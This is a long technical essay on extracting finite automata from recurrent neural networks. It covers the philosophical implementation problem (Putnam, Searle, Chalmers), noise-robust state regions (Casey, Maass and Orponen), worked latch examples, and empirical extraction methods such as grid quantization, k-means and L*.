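The analyst still has some freedom with networks that predict the next symbol, like the one Cleeremans and colleagues trained. Such a network typically gives every symbol a nonzero score, so the analyst has to choose a threshold to get a language of permitted strings, and different thresholds may give different languages. The paradox also applies in full when someone runs a network without input and reads symbols off its hidden states.

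Kolen allowed one exception to both objections. If an engineer trains a network only to obtain a DFA and then throws the network away, its actual dynamics may not matter.

### Can a rock run any automaton?

Kolen and Pollack compared their result with two philosophical arguments that go further. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that a wall is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same formal structure as the program. He argued more generally that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, so that a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only when somebody treats it as one, whereas an object has mass regardless of how anyone treats it.

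Hilary Putnam gave a detailed proof of a similar claim in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It states that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton without input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction:

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
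2. Divide the period into seven intervals of a minute each, and let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of physical states the rock passes through in them.
3. Choose an automaton, for example one that alternates between states A and B.
4. Let A stand for s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and let B stand for s₂, s₄ and s₆. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

A similar grouping works for any other automaton without input. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output relation. Kolen and Pollack noted that neither Putnam nor Searle had considered complexity classes, and saw their own contribution as addressing them.

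Putnam partitions the rock's state space after the event, to fit a machine he chose beforehand. An analyst does much the same when labeling each hidden state of a network with the automaton state reached by the string that produced it. Any reply to Putnam could therefore provide a test that an extracted automaton should pass.

### The transitions that never occur

Chalmers objected to the transitions. He did not object to the strange grouping of physical states, because no objective line seemed to separate natural states from unnatural ones. An automaton's table covers every combination of state and input, including those that a particular run never reaches. A physical system implements the automaton only if it would follow every entry in the table. If it were in any physical state that maps to S, however it got there, and received input I, it would have to move to a state that maps to the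 correct successor.

Putnam's rock fails to implement the automaton for two reasons. In slightly different surroundings, it might not have gone from A to B. And if the automaton also has states C and D that the run never visits, nothing in the rock corresponds to the transition from C to D. The construction matches a single trace of the automaton, which is a much weaker condition than matching its transition table.

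Chalmers found that this gap is easy to close for automata without input. The system needs only a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is set to. Each dial position provides a separate series of clock states, and these series can cover the states that the original run missed. Chalmers concluded that automata without input have too little structure to be interesting, because each state has only one successor. Kolen and Pollack's wheel at a fixed speed is a system of this kind.

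When an automaton takes input, one state can have several successors. A rock with a clock then no longer qualifies as an implementation, because it goes through the same series of states whatever the input. Omlin and Giles's grid extraction partly meets Chalmers's condition. It tries every input symbol from every state it finds, so it covers transitions that no single run would need. But it tries them from only one hidden state in each cell, and the condition applies to every hidden state in the cell.

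Chalmers also found a more troublesome loophole. Suppose a system records all its past inputs, so that every input sequence leads to a different physical state. One can then assign each record to the automaton state that its sequence should reach, and every required transition holds. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs zero. With a dial and an input record added, it implements an automaton that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

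Some recurrent networks keep such a record without any added equipment, as van Rossem and Saxe's did before its hidden states merged. If we group the unmerged states by whether the string has an odd or even number of 1s, all the transitions are correct, including those a given run does not use. Chalmers's requirement therefore rules out the rock but not the tags.

Chalmers's solution uses automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to a separate physical region. False implementations are still conceivable, but they require every component to record all the components of the previous step. With three components, the system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. This solution does not help the DFA, because its states have no components. Chalmers also suggested, but did not develop, an idea that is more useful for extraction: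 a single uniform causal mechanism should underlie each transition of the automaton. In a network, this mechanism would be the shared feature that distinguishes the network's own states from an observer's tags.

### Later answers

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a version of Putnam's argument using another wheel, which Alan Turing described in 1950. It makes a third of a turn each second unless a brake holds it, and it lights a lamp in one of its three positions. With the brake as input, it is a three-state automaton. But if the brake stays off for the whole run, the wheel goes through its positions in a fixed order, and a simple counter can match that order under Putnam's grouping. Bishop then imagined a conscious robot with a known, fixed input, and deleted one by one the transitions that it never makes. Bishop found it implausible that these deletions could make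 the robot's experience fade, and concluded that the unused transitions cannot matter to experience.

Even if Bishop is right about experience, the argument doesn't apply to extraction, because anyone who uses an automaton to predict a network's response to a new string needs the transitions that Bishop deleted. The example does show that a single recorded run can establish little, since a counter could have produced the same sequence of states.

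The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes several other replies that restrict how an observer may group physical states. Jack Copeland objected in 1996 to groupings that someone constructs after the computation is already known. His objection is a reason to fix the cells using one set of strings and test the extracted automaton on others. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that the physical states behind one computational state should resemble each other. That would exclude Putnam's rock, but if resemblance means closeness in state space, it would also exclude legitimate groupings of network states, because hidden states that are far apart can respond identically to all later input.

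In 2024, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter condition, that each physical state must carry the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. In the encyclopedia's example, a rock warms in the sun and an observer reads its successive temperatures as 0, 1, 0, 1. The mapping fails because the temperature shows which of the two 0s the rock has reached, but the symbol 0 does not. According to Kersten's (2026) review of their book on this account, *The Physical Signature of Computation*, they reject a construction modelled on Chalmers's for the same reason.

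Read strictly, this condition rules out the input record, because a record reveals the whole path to the current state. It would also rule out a network whose hidden states keep traces of the path, such as the one Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained, even when those traces don't affect later outputs. That seems too strict for anyone who wants to know whether a network uses an automaton's states, since a network could use them and also carry information it doesn't use.

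In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their account on interventions. If someone changes the low-level system and lets it run, translating the outcome into the automaton's terms must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the automaton and running it. This makes Chalmers's requirement testable by experiment, although 2025 results on over-flexible mappings show that the translation needs limits.

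Each of these replies leaves some choice to the observer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a device that can count as AND or OR depending on what uses its output. For instance, a gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage means 1, but OR if low voltage means 1. Both readings fit every input, so Chalmers's requirement does not rule out either. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, similarly argued that theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion remain compatible with a weaker version of it. Chalmers had accepted some of this in 1996, noting that most systems implement more than one automaton and that an observer may choose which to describe, though whether a given description is correct remains an objective matter.

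Searle anticipated the technical replies. He granted that a tighter definition of computation, with causal relations between states, could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar. But he thought the claim about syntax would survive, because someone still has to treat a voltage as a symbol. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) similarly describes symbolic computation as a description that depends on a "mapmaker", a conscious agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states.

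Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer that this objection conflates different kinds of choice. An interpreter can assign labels freely. A scientist's choice of partition is less free, because it leads to predictions that interventions can refute. And some features of a system's organization depend on its dynamics alone. Ma and Kanai are writing about consciousness, but the distinction fits an extracted automaton closely. Swapping the names "accept" and "reject" turns a DFA into one for the complement language without changing its states or transitions. The choice of cells is more constrained, since a cell that contains two hidden states with different futures will lead to a wrong prediction on some string, whatever the analyst calls it.

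## Check whether the network has state regions that survive noise

If a set of cells is to predict a network's outputs on every string, each symbol must carry all the hidden states in one cell into the same next cell. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, built a definition on this property. Write f_k for the recurrent map with its input fixed at symbol k, and f_k(X) for the set of points to which it carries a set X. A network behaves as a given DFA if each state j of the DFA has a region X_j of the state space such that:

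1. Every region contains at least one point, and no two regions overlap. They need not fill the state space.
2. The network's initial hidden state lies in the region of the start state.
3. f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_i whenever symbol k takes state j to state i.
4. The network's output is "accept" everywhere in X_j if j is an accepting state, and "reject" everywhere in X_j if it is not.

The second condition puts the network in the right region before the first symbol, and the third keeps it in the right region after every further symbol. The outputs are therefore right for strings of any length, which no finite set of test strings could guarantee. Each transition requires checking one inclusion, so a two-state machine with three input symbols requires six checks.

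Without noise, these conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a network recognizes a regular language without error, and let X_j contain every hidden state that the network reaches on a string leading the minimal DFA to j. Two such sets can't overlap, because from a shared hidden state the network would have to both accept and reject some continuation. The other conditions also hold. But these sets are just the observer's tags again, and they may consist of isolated points scattered across the state space. Even a network that keeps a separate hidden state for every string would meet the conditions.

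### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the minimal DFA. As Carrasco and colleagues state the result, the network must have disjoint closed regions, one for each state, and each region must have an interior, so it can't be a mere collection of points.

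"Robustly" means that the network must answer correctly on every string, even if noise changes each activation by any amount up to a fixed limit ε after every step. A network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time doesn't qualify, and neither does one that fails only on very long strings.

Let R_j be the set of all hidden states that the network can reach, with some permitted noise, on some string that leads the minimal DFA to state j. Suppose R_i and R_j share a hidden state h for different i and j. Because the DFA is minimal, some continuation z leads to acceptance from one of the DFA states i and j and to rejection from the other. If the network reads z from h without further noise, it ends at a single vector, which can't be both accepting and rejecting. So R_i and R_j do not overlap. Since the noise can move a hidden state anywhere within ε, each transition ends at least ε inside the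 correct region.

The argument works only for the minimal DFA. A larger DFA for the same language has two states that accept exactly the same continuations, so a network can mix those states without making errors.

Noise also limits the number of states. Each region contains a box at least ε wide in every direction, so a network of N units with activations between 0 and 1 can have at most (1/ε)^N regions. For eight units and ε = 0.1, the limit is 100 million.

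Casey's 1996 paper also drew the corollary that networks which compute reliably in noise can perform only finite-state computations, but the proof was faulty. Maass and Orponen took up the same problem in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), and an earlier conference version names two errors in Casey's proof. First, the proof argues that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with an interior. But infinitely many disjoint intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Second, it borrows from the proof of the main theorem, which assumes that the network's language is regular, the very thing the corollary had to show.

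*Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) restates the theorem in a form general enough for the corollary and gives a corrected proof. The counterexample depends on intervals that shrink towards zero width, but noise of a fixed size gives every region a minimum width. For someone who already has an extracted automaton, the theorem about regions matters more than the corollary.

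### Why a fine enough grid then finds the machine

If a network satisfies Casey's requirement, any two hidden states that it reaches without noise and that belong to different DFA states must differ by more than 2ε in at least one unit. Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both in every unit, and noise could move the network to that point from either state.

A cell no wider than 2ε therefore never contains hidden states from two different DFA states. With ε = 0.1, a grid of five intervals per unit is fine enough. Grid extraction follows only the first hidden state it finds in each cell, which is harmless here because the network accepts the same continuations from every hidden state it reaches in that cell. The extracted machine may have many redundant states, but minimizing it gives the correct DFA. Every finer grid gives the same DFA after minimization.

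Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this as Casey's proof that the grid method is consistent: a finite number of equal hypercubes is always enough to cover the regions without ambiguity. (Blair and Pollack later developed an analysis of increasing precision that doesn't need a fixed grid.)

The result can also count against a network. The six-unit network of Giles and colleagues gave the ten-state machine only at q = 2, 3 and 4. If the network had implemented the ten-state DFA reliably under noise of size ε, every grid with at least 1/(2ε) intervals per unit would have given the same machine. The network therefore did not have ten robust regions, even though extraction with coarse grids recovered the grammar.

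### A one-unit latch

A single unit is enough to compare a network that has robust regions with one that does not. Its activation x lies between −1 and 1, and at each step

x' = tanh(wx + u)

The input u is +3 for "set", −3 for "reset" and 0 for a blank. The unit should store whether the last instruction was set or reset, through any number of blanks that follow. It starts in the reset condition and accepts if x is above zero. The minimal DFA has two states.

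With w = 2, the two regions can be x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −0.5. From x ≥ 0.5, a blank gives at least tanh(1), which is about 0.76. A set instruction also gives at least 0.76, even from x = −1, because tanh(−2 + 3) = tanh(1). By symmetry, a blank from x ≤ −0.5 gives at most −0.76, as does a reset from either region. All six transitions end at least 0.26 inside the correct region, so noise of up to 0.26 per step can't move the state out of it, however long the string, provided the noisy activation stays between −1 and 1.

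The analyst still chooses where to cut, but any cut between −0.5 and 0.5 gives the same two-state machine, with or without such noise.

Starting the regions at 0.44 instead of 0.5 raises the noise tolerance slightly, to 0.266, the maximum for any choice of regions. Larger noise can make the latch fail, though not at once. If noise subtracts 0.3 at every step, a set value that has settled at 0.96 falls to 0.66, 0.57 and 0.51 on the first three blanks and turns negative on the twelfth, so tests with strings of ten symbols would not have revealed the failure.

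With w = 0.5, a set instruction still brings x close to 1, but x then falls to about 0.46, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 over the next four blanks. If an analyst counts the unit as "set" while x is above some threshold, the length of the memory they find depends on that threshold.

| Cut | Blanks for which x stays above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 9 |

The dynamics here aren't chaotic. Near zero, each blank halves the distance between two activations, so λ is −0.693. Making the cut ten times smaller adds ln(10)/0.693, or about 3.3, blanks to the apparent memory. Kolen's sensitive networks followed the same logarithmic relationship, with finer cells adding a few more steps of correct prediction. A negative λ therefore removes the objection from sensitive dynamics but doesn't guarantee that a machine is independent of how the observer divides the state space.

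This unit also shows why the four conditions must include noise. Blanks never change the sign of x, so in exact arithmetic the regions x > 0 and x < 0 meet all four conditions, and the unit stores its last instruction forever. But the two regions have no gap between them. If noise subtracts 0.1 at every step, a set value turns negative on the third blank, and smaller noise has the same effect after more blanks.

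Suppose instead that the unit's own output threshold is 0.2. The two-blank memory is then a property of the network, and the minimal DFA has four states: just set, one blank later, two blanks later, and off. Noise of 0.01 per step doesn't change this automaton. A fading memory can implement an automaton robustly if the task only involves the recent past. To remember an instruction over any number of blanks, the unit needs two separate values at which x can settle, which requires w above 1.

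A larger w doesn't always help. At w = 3 the unit holds its value better on blanks, but a set instruction that arrives when x is near −1 moves x to about tanh(−3 + 3) = 0. Condition 3 must hold for every symbol, so the latch fails it on "set".

Regions can also survive noise when the dynamics inside them are chaotic. For example, the chaotic map x → 3.6x(1−x) alternates between two intervals. If noise shifts x by up to 0.003 at each step, the slightly wider intervals from 0.312 to 0.641 and from 0.770 to 0.903 still map into each other.

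### Looking for regions in a trained network

The easiest check is to repeat a single symbol many times. If the automaton has a loop on symbol k at state j, then f_k(X_j) ⊆ X_j, and a long run of k should keep the hidden state in X_j. According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey proved that each loop requires an attracting set in the network's state space. In their own experiments, loops appeared as attracting fixed points, and longer cycles as attracting periodic orbits. If a network tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even, a long run of 1s should therefore make its hidden state alternate between two places.

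A slow drift during such a run is a bad sign. Tiňo and colleagues studied networks that were correct on short strings but poor on long ones. Regions that at first acted as states gradually degraded as the same symbol was repeated, although the correct transition diagram could still be extracted. Carrasco and colleagues also say that clusters in trained networks commonly blur and eventually merge on strings much longer than those in training. So an analyst can extract the correct grammar from a network that has no lasting regions for its states.

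A more demanding check is to add noise directly while running the network on long strings. The analyst changes every activation by a random amount of up to ε after each step and compares the network's answers with the automaton's. Raising ε until errors appear gives an estimate of how much noise the states survive. The estimate may be too high, because random noise rarely produces the worst case. In the latch at w = 2, random values between −0.3 and 0.3 would seldom stay close to −0.3 for twelve steps in a row.

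Sometimes the analyst can prove that regions exist. The analyst first draws a box, with some margin, around the hidden states that carry each automaton state's tag. In a plain recurrent network, each unit applies an increasing function to a weighted sum, so its lowest value over a box is found by using the lowest activation wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative. The reverse gives its highest value. If, for every box and symbol, these ranges lie at least ε inside the box for the next automaton state, condition 3 holds even with noise. If the initial state and outputs are also correct, the network computes the automaton on all strings. A failed attempt is less informative, because the network may have regions that boxes fit badly.

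### What noise allows a network to compute

Casey required the output to always be right, which is impossible under many realistic kinds of noise. Maass and Orponen point out that Gaussian noise on the units can produce any hidden state during any computation, so some wrong answers are unavoidable. They required only that the network give the right answer with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero.

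Under this weaker requirement, they proved that a noisy network can recognize only regular languages. The theorem holds even with unlimited weight precision and computing time, provided the noise has a probability density without arbitrarily sharp variations, except possibly across the borders of finitely many pieces of the state space. The proof treats the whole probability distribution over hidden states as the network's state. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the network must give the same answer for both when any continuation is added to each. Because noise smooths the distributions, only finitely many can differ clearly from one another.

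They also proved a converse for bounded noise. For every regular language over two symbols, some recurrent network recognizes the language with perfect reliability despite any noise of size up to some bound η.

Without noise, recurrent networks can do much more. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* (Siegelmann, 1996) summarizes results for networks with a piecewise linear activation function. With integer weights, these networks are equivalent to finite automata. With rational weights, they are equivalent to Turing machines (the standard model of a general-purpose computer), and with arbitrary real weights they are more powerful than Turing machines. The extra power depends on hidden states that store unlimited information in their later digits, which noise destroys. This bears on Kolen and Pollack's paradox because, once the inputs, the output threshold and the noise are fixed,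 no choice of cells can make a reliable network's language non-regular.

Unbounded noise restricts networks further. Maass and Sontag (1999) showed in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution* that under Gaussian and similar noise, recurrent networks can recognize only definite languages, not all regular ones. A language is definite if, for some fixed number r, whether a string of at least r symbols belongs to it depends only on the last r symbols. For example, a network with Gaussian noise can recognize the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0.

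Maass and Sontag's proof assumes that the noise can reach a large enough part of the state space from any state. At every step, there is then at least a small probability c that the new hidden state comes from one fixed distribution, regardless of the previous state. The difference between any two distributions over hidden states is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c with each symbol. Once (1 − c)^r is below 2ρ, anything before the last r symbols cannot change the answer.

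Whether this matters in practice depends on c. For a network that must be right 90 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.4. The limit on memory is then 23 symbols with c = 0.01 and about 223,000 with c = 10⁻⁶. Under Gaussian noise, the latch at w = 2 must eventually lose its stored state, so its regions have a finite lifetime, but that lifetime may be far longer than any string the network will process. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, it pushes the state towards zero by more than 0.26 only about once in ten million steps. Even then, a settled value of 0.96 would usually drop to about 0.7 and recover.

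### Networks built to hold an automaton

Several researchers have shown how to choose weights so that a network with smooth activation functions simulates a given DFA on strings of any length. One method, by Carrasco and colleagues, is simple enough to work through. It applies to a second-order network, in which each input symbol has its own set of weights.

The network has one unit for each DFA state. On symbol k, unit i receives a connection of weight H from unit j if k takes state j to state i, and no connection from j otherwise. Each unit also has a bias of −H/2. Its next activation is

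x_i' = g( H · (sum of x_j over all j that k takes to i) − H/2 )

where g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The network is in state i when unit i is high and all the others are low.

In the four-state DFA for strings without 000, at most three states go to the same state on one symbol, as when a 1 takes A, B and C to A. Let "low" mean at most 0.05 and "high" at least 0.9, and set H = 9. A unit that should become high receives at least 0.9 from the previous high unit, so its new activation is at least g(9 × (0.9 − 0.5)), or 0.973. A unit that should become low receives at most three low activations, so its new activation is at most g(9 × (0.15 − 0.5)), or 0.041. Both results are within the bounds, so the four regions satisfy condition 3, even with noise of 0.008.

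If H is below about 8.4, no choice of bounds passes this test for the example. The network may still work, because the test covers the worst points of each region, which strings may never reach. Carrasco and colleagues found that the required H grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of states that converge on one state, and doesn't depend on the number of input symbols.

Omlin and Giles had published a similar construction in 1996, based on the fixed points of the logistic function, in which some connections had a weight of −H. In *Analog Stable Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks*, Šíma (1997) proved more generally that any recurrent network of threshold units, which switch abruptly between two values, has a stable counterpart with smooth units. Researchers have known how to build finite automata from threshold units since the 1940s, and Šíma's result extends those designs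 to sigmoid networks.

These constructions show that continuous activations can amount to discrete states. They don't show that training produces such networks, although the merging of hidden states that van Rossem and Saxe observed is one way it might. They can also be used to test an extraction program. If the program can't recover the DFA from a network built to implement it, we can learn little about trained networks from its failures on them.

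### Why finite precision does not answer Kolen

This check is still needed even though any network that runs on a computer is already a finite automaton and its cells therefore can't split forever.

That is true, but the automaton is far too large to use, because eight 32-bit units give about 10^77 states. Storing the activations in 32 bits amounts to extraction with a grid of about four billion cells per unit, and changing the number format changes the grid and therefore the automaton. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the latch at w = 0.5 loses a set value after about 150 blanks, when x becomes too small to store and rounds to zero. In 64-bit arithmetic this takes about 1,075 blanks. Exact automata for these two programs would have to count the blanks, so they would have very different numbers of states even though the weights are the same.

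The doubling map is an even clearer case. A 64-bit floating-point number between 1/2 and 1 has 53 binary digits, and each doubling removes the first of them. The program is therefore a finite machine that reaches exactly zero after at most 53 steps and stays there, even though the map it was meant to compute is chaotic.

Rounding is more useful as an example of noise, which is how Casey's work treats it. If a network's regions survive errors as large as rounding errors, its automaton doesn't depend on the number format. But surviving rounding alone is a weak result, because errors of 10⁻⁷ still allow up to 10^56 regions in eight units, and finding them might take a grid of five million intervals per unit. With errors of 0.1, there can be at most 10^8 regions, and five intervals per unit are enough to find them. Anyone who says that a network has state regions should also say how much noise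 they survive.

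## Change the quantization and compare the machines

If a network's state regions survive noise of size ε, every grid with at least 1/(2ε) intervals per unit gives the same DFA after minimization. An analyst who does not know ε can still check whether different grids give the same minimized DFA.

1. Extract an automaton at several resolutions, for example at every q from 2 to 10. Include odd values, because every even q cuts each unit's range at its midpoint, and even grids may agree only because they share that cut.
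2. Minimize each automaton.
3. Compare the minimal machines two at a time. Begin with both in their start states, feed them the same symbols, shortest strings first, and note each pair of states they reach. If one machine accepts where the other rejects, the string that led there separates them. If the search runs out of new pairs first, the machines accept the same language.
4. Give the network each separating string and discard the machine that got it wrong.

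When two machines give opposite answers on a string, exactly one of them disagrees with the network and can be ruled out. The other may still disagree with the network on a different string.

### How long a separating string can be

Two machines with m and n states have at most mn pairs of states. Counting these pairs shows only that some separating string has at most mn − 1 symbols, as Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) point out in *Remarks on Separating Words*. Minimization lowers this limit to m + n − 2, the smallest that holds for all machines.

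This limit follows from minimizing the two machines as one machine with m + n states. Minimization starts with two blocks, the accepting and the rejecting states, which the empty string separates. Each round then allows separating strings one symbol longer and, until the process stops, adds at least one block. Since there can't be more blocks than states, the process stops within m + n − 2 rounds. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the corresponding limit of n − 2 for the states of a single n-state machine.

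If two machines with 10 and 100 states differ, some string of at most 108 symbols distinguishes them, whereas counting pairs of states would give a limit of 999. Comparing a machine with the network is much harder. By the same formula, the shortest string on which a network of eight 32-bit units disagrees with a ten-state DFA could have about 10^77 symbols, roughly as many as the network has possible states.

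When the fading unit from the noise check (w = 0.5) starts from its settled reset value, −0.998, eight of the nine grids from q = 2 to q = 10 give the two-state machine that stores the last instruction through any number of blanks. At q = 7, the minimal machine has four states and forgets a set instruction on the third blank. The middle interval of that grid runs from −0.14 to 0.14. The search first enters this interval at −0.11 and labels it "reject", but a set value also falls into it on the third blank, at 0.11.

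The shortest string that separates these two machines can have at most 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 symbols, and it does have four, a set followed by three blanks. After that string the unit's activation is 0.11, so the unit accepts, while the four-state machine wrongly rejects the string. In exact arithmetic, the two-state machine matches the unit's output on every string.

The unit still has no pair of regions that survives noise, which is why the exception at q = 7 occurred. Another occurs at q = 15, where the machine has five states and forgets on the fourth blank. With w = 2, where two regions do survive noise, every grid gives the two-state machine. The separating string showed what the fading unit outputs, but it could not show whether the unit has two lasting states.

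### Using disagreements to refine the cells

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) built an extraction method on this test in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They compare a machine made from cells of the state space with a minimal DFA that L*, a classical algorithm, generates as a hypothesis. L* learns an automaton from information about whether particular strings belong to the language, and here the network classifies those strings.

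The method searches both machines in parallel. Suppose strings u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* machine. Because that machine is minimal, for some continuation w it accepts one of uw and vw and rejects the other. The method runs the network on both strings. If the L* machine misclassifies either one, L* receives that string as a counterexample. The method splits the cell only if the L* machine classifies both correctly, because the network then also accepts one and rejects the other.

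Looking for disagreements in this way finds errors that ordinary testing misses. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The method found within seconds that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling for 400 seconds found no errors.

Weiss and colleagues also tried Omlin and Giles's grid at q = 2 on their own networks, the smallest of which had 2^50 cells. The extraction did not finish in 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. Almost no string of 1,000 symbols had a complete path through them, but on the strings that did, the machines were often more than 99 per cent accurate. They warn that with so many cells, each hidden state the search explored may have had a cell to itself. Agreement at very fine resolutions is therefore weak evidence unless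 many hidden states share each cell.

### Several machines that fit the same training data

Omlin and Giles's 1996 experiment is the classic study of how the extracted machine varies with the quantization grid. The target was a randomly generated language whose minimal DFA has ten states. They listed 1,000 strings in order of length, alternating between members and non-members, and formed five training sets from the first 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000. On each set they trained 25 networks of eight units until each network classified every training string correctly.

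From each network they extracted a DFA at every q from 2 to 10, minimized it, and kept it if it was consistent, meaning that it classified the whole training set correctly. Some machines at q = 2 or 3 failed. Often several different machines from one network passed, so performance on the training set was not enough to choose between them.

Omlin and Giles proposed taking the smallest consistent machine, which in their experiments was always the first to appear as q rose from 2. They justified the rule by Occam's razor and suspected that larger machines overfit the training strings. The table gives average errors, in per cent, on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each.

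| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent DFA | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
| 700 | 7.68 | 0.92 | 6.79 |
| 300 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |
| 100 | 47.47 | 37.38 | 40.82 |
| 50 | 60.24 | 41.70 | 40.97 |

With 300 or more training strings, the smallest machine clearly matched the language best. The paper's claim that it always beat both the network and the other machines is slightly too strong, because with 50 training strings the other machines made marginally fewer errors, although the difference was not statistically significant.

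The rule suits someone who wants the grammar and has reason to think it is small. It stops too early for someone who wants to describe the network, because it doesn't try the finer grids that could show whether the machine stays the same. Omlin and Giles noted that the minimized machine may be identical over a range of q, which is the pattern to look for.

### When the machine is more accurate than the network

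The first row of the table also puts bounds on fidelity, which the experiment did not measure. Because there are only two possible answers, a machine and a network disagree on a string exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are a and b, the fraction of strings on which they disagree is between |a − b| and a + b.

For the smallest machine these limits are 4.57 and 4.61 per cent, so it misdescribed the network on nearly every string that the network got wrong. On such strings, a machine that is more accurate than its network describes the task rather than the network.

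The larger machines, with 4.41 per cent errors, may not have reproduced the network's mistakes, because similar error rates can come from errors on different strings. They could have disagreed with the network on anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 9 per cent of strings, so they may have been much more faithful to it than the smallest machine or considerably less. On strings of up to 15 symbols, the networks erred on 0.84 per cent and the larger machines on 0.18 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 0.66 per cent.

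*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger gap. It uses the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, one of which is the language of strings without 000. After 40 or more passes through the training data, the network for this language classified all test strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, but fewer than 1 per cent of the test strings of 200 symbols. (The table's caption calls these figures errors, but the text treats them as accuracies.) The extracted DFA classified all of the long strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of them.

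An inaccurate DFA can still classify long strings more accurately than the network it was extracted from. Wang and colleagues trained two nine-unit networks that made no errors on strings of up to 15 symbols. The extracted DFAs were 93 and 98 per cent accurate on those strings, and so disagreed with their networks on 7 and 2 per cent of them. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the DFAs made fewer errors than the networks. Most long random strings lie outside the two languages, and the DFAs correctly rejected most of them.

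### How the number of clusters affects extraction

In that study, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much extraction depends on the analyst's choices. For each grammar, they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden states. They grouped each network's hidden states by k-means, which divides points into a chosen number K of clusters around central points. For each cluster and input symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition, and then they minimized the resulting automaton. They did this for every K from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions per grammar.

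The extracted DFA classified every test string correctly in 75 per cent of the extractions on average. The rate was 100 per cent for the easiest grammar, which allows only strings of 1s, and 50 per cent for the hardest. For five of the seven grammars, results were poor and variable when K was below 8. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because three or four clusters can't produce the five-state machine the hardest grammar needs. Minimization can merge surplus clusters but can't restore a distinction that the clustering has lost, so starting with too many clusters is safer than starting with too few.

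*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) applied the same design to other kinds of recurrent network, and *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports the same success rates. All of these rates measure agreement with the grammar, and they show that the correct grammar can often be recovered over a range of K. This is good evidence that the choice of cells does not entirely determine the result.

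Wang and colleagues also presented their results as an answer to Kolen because extraction was insensitive to the initial hidden state. But they trained a separate network from each initial state, so they tested whether training succeeds from different starting points. Kolen's argument is about nearby hidden states within a single network.

Some of the extracted machines had one or two more states than the grammar required, even after minimization. The training strings all had at least three symbols, and the extra states made the machines reject shorter strings. An analyst could easily check whether the network also rejects these strings, since each such machine differs from the grammar's own DFA only on strings of at most two symbols.

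Researchers still often choose the clustering by accuracy. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* tried two density-based alternatives to k-means and found no clear benefit. For Cebuano word inflection, its extracted machine had 280 states and a handwritten one had 30, yet both were right on 86.5 per cent of the test words. The equal scores don't show whether the extra 250 states come from the network or from the clustering.

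### Joining hidden states that lie close together

A newer method avoids fixing the number of cells in advance and never discards an observed transition. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic and to simulate Turing machines. A controller moves over an unlimited board of squares. At each step it reads the symbol on its square, writes a symbol there and moves. The symbol it reads also selects the matrix that multiplies its hidden state:

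h(t) = A[x(t)] h(t−1)

The extracted machine is a transducer, which is an automaton that produces an output with each transition. Here the output is the symbol written together with the move. The extraction works as follows:

1. Run the controller on sample inputs, letting its own actions determine what it reads next. Record each hidden state, symbol, output and next hidden state.
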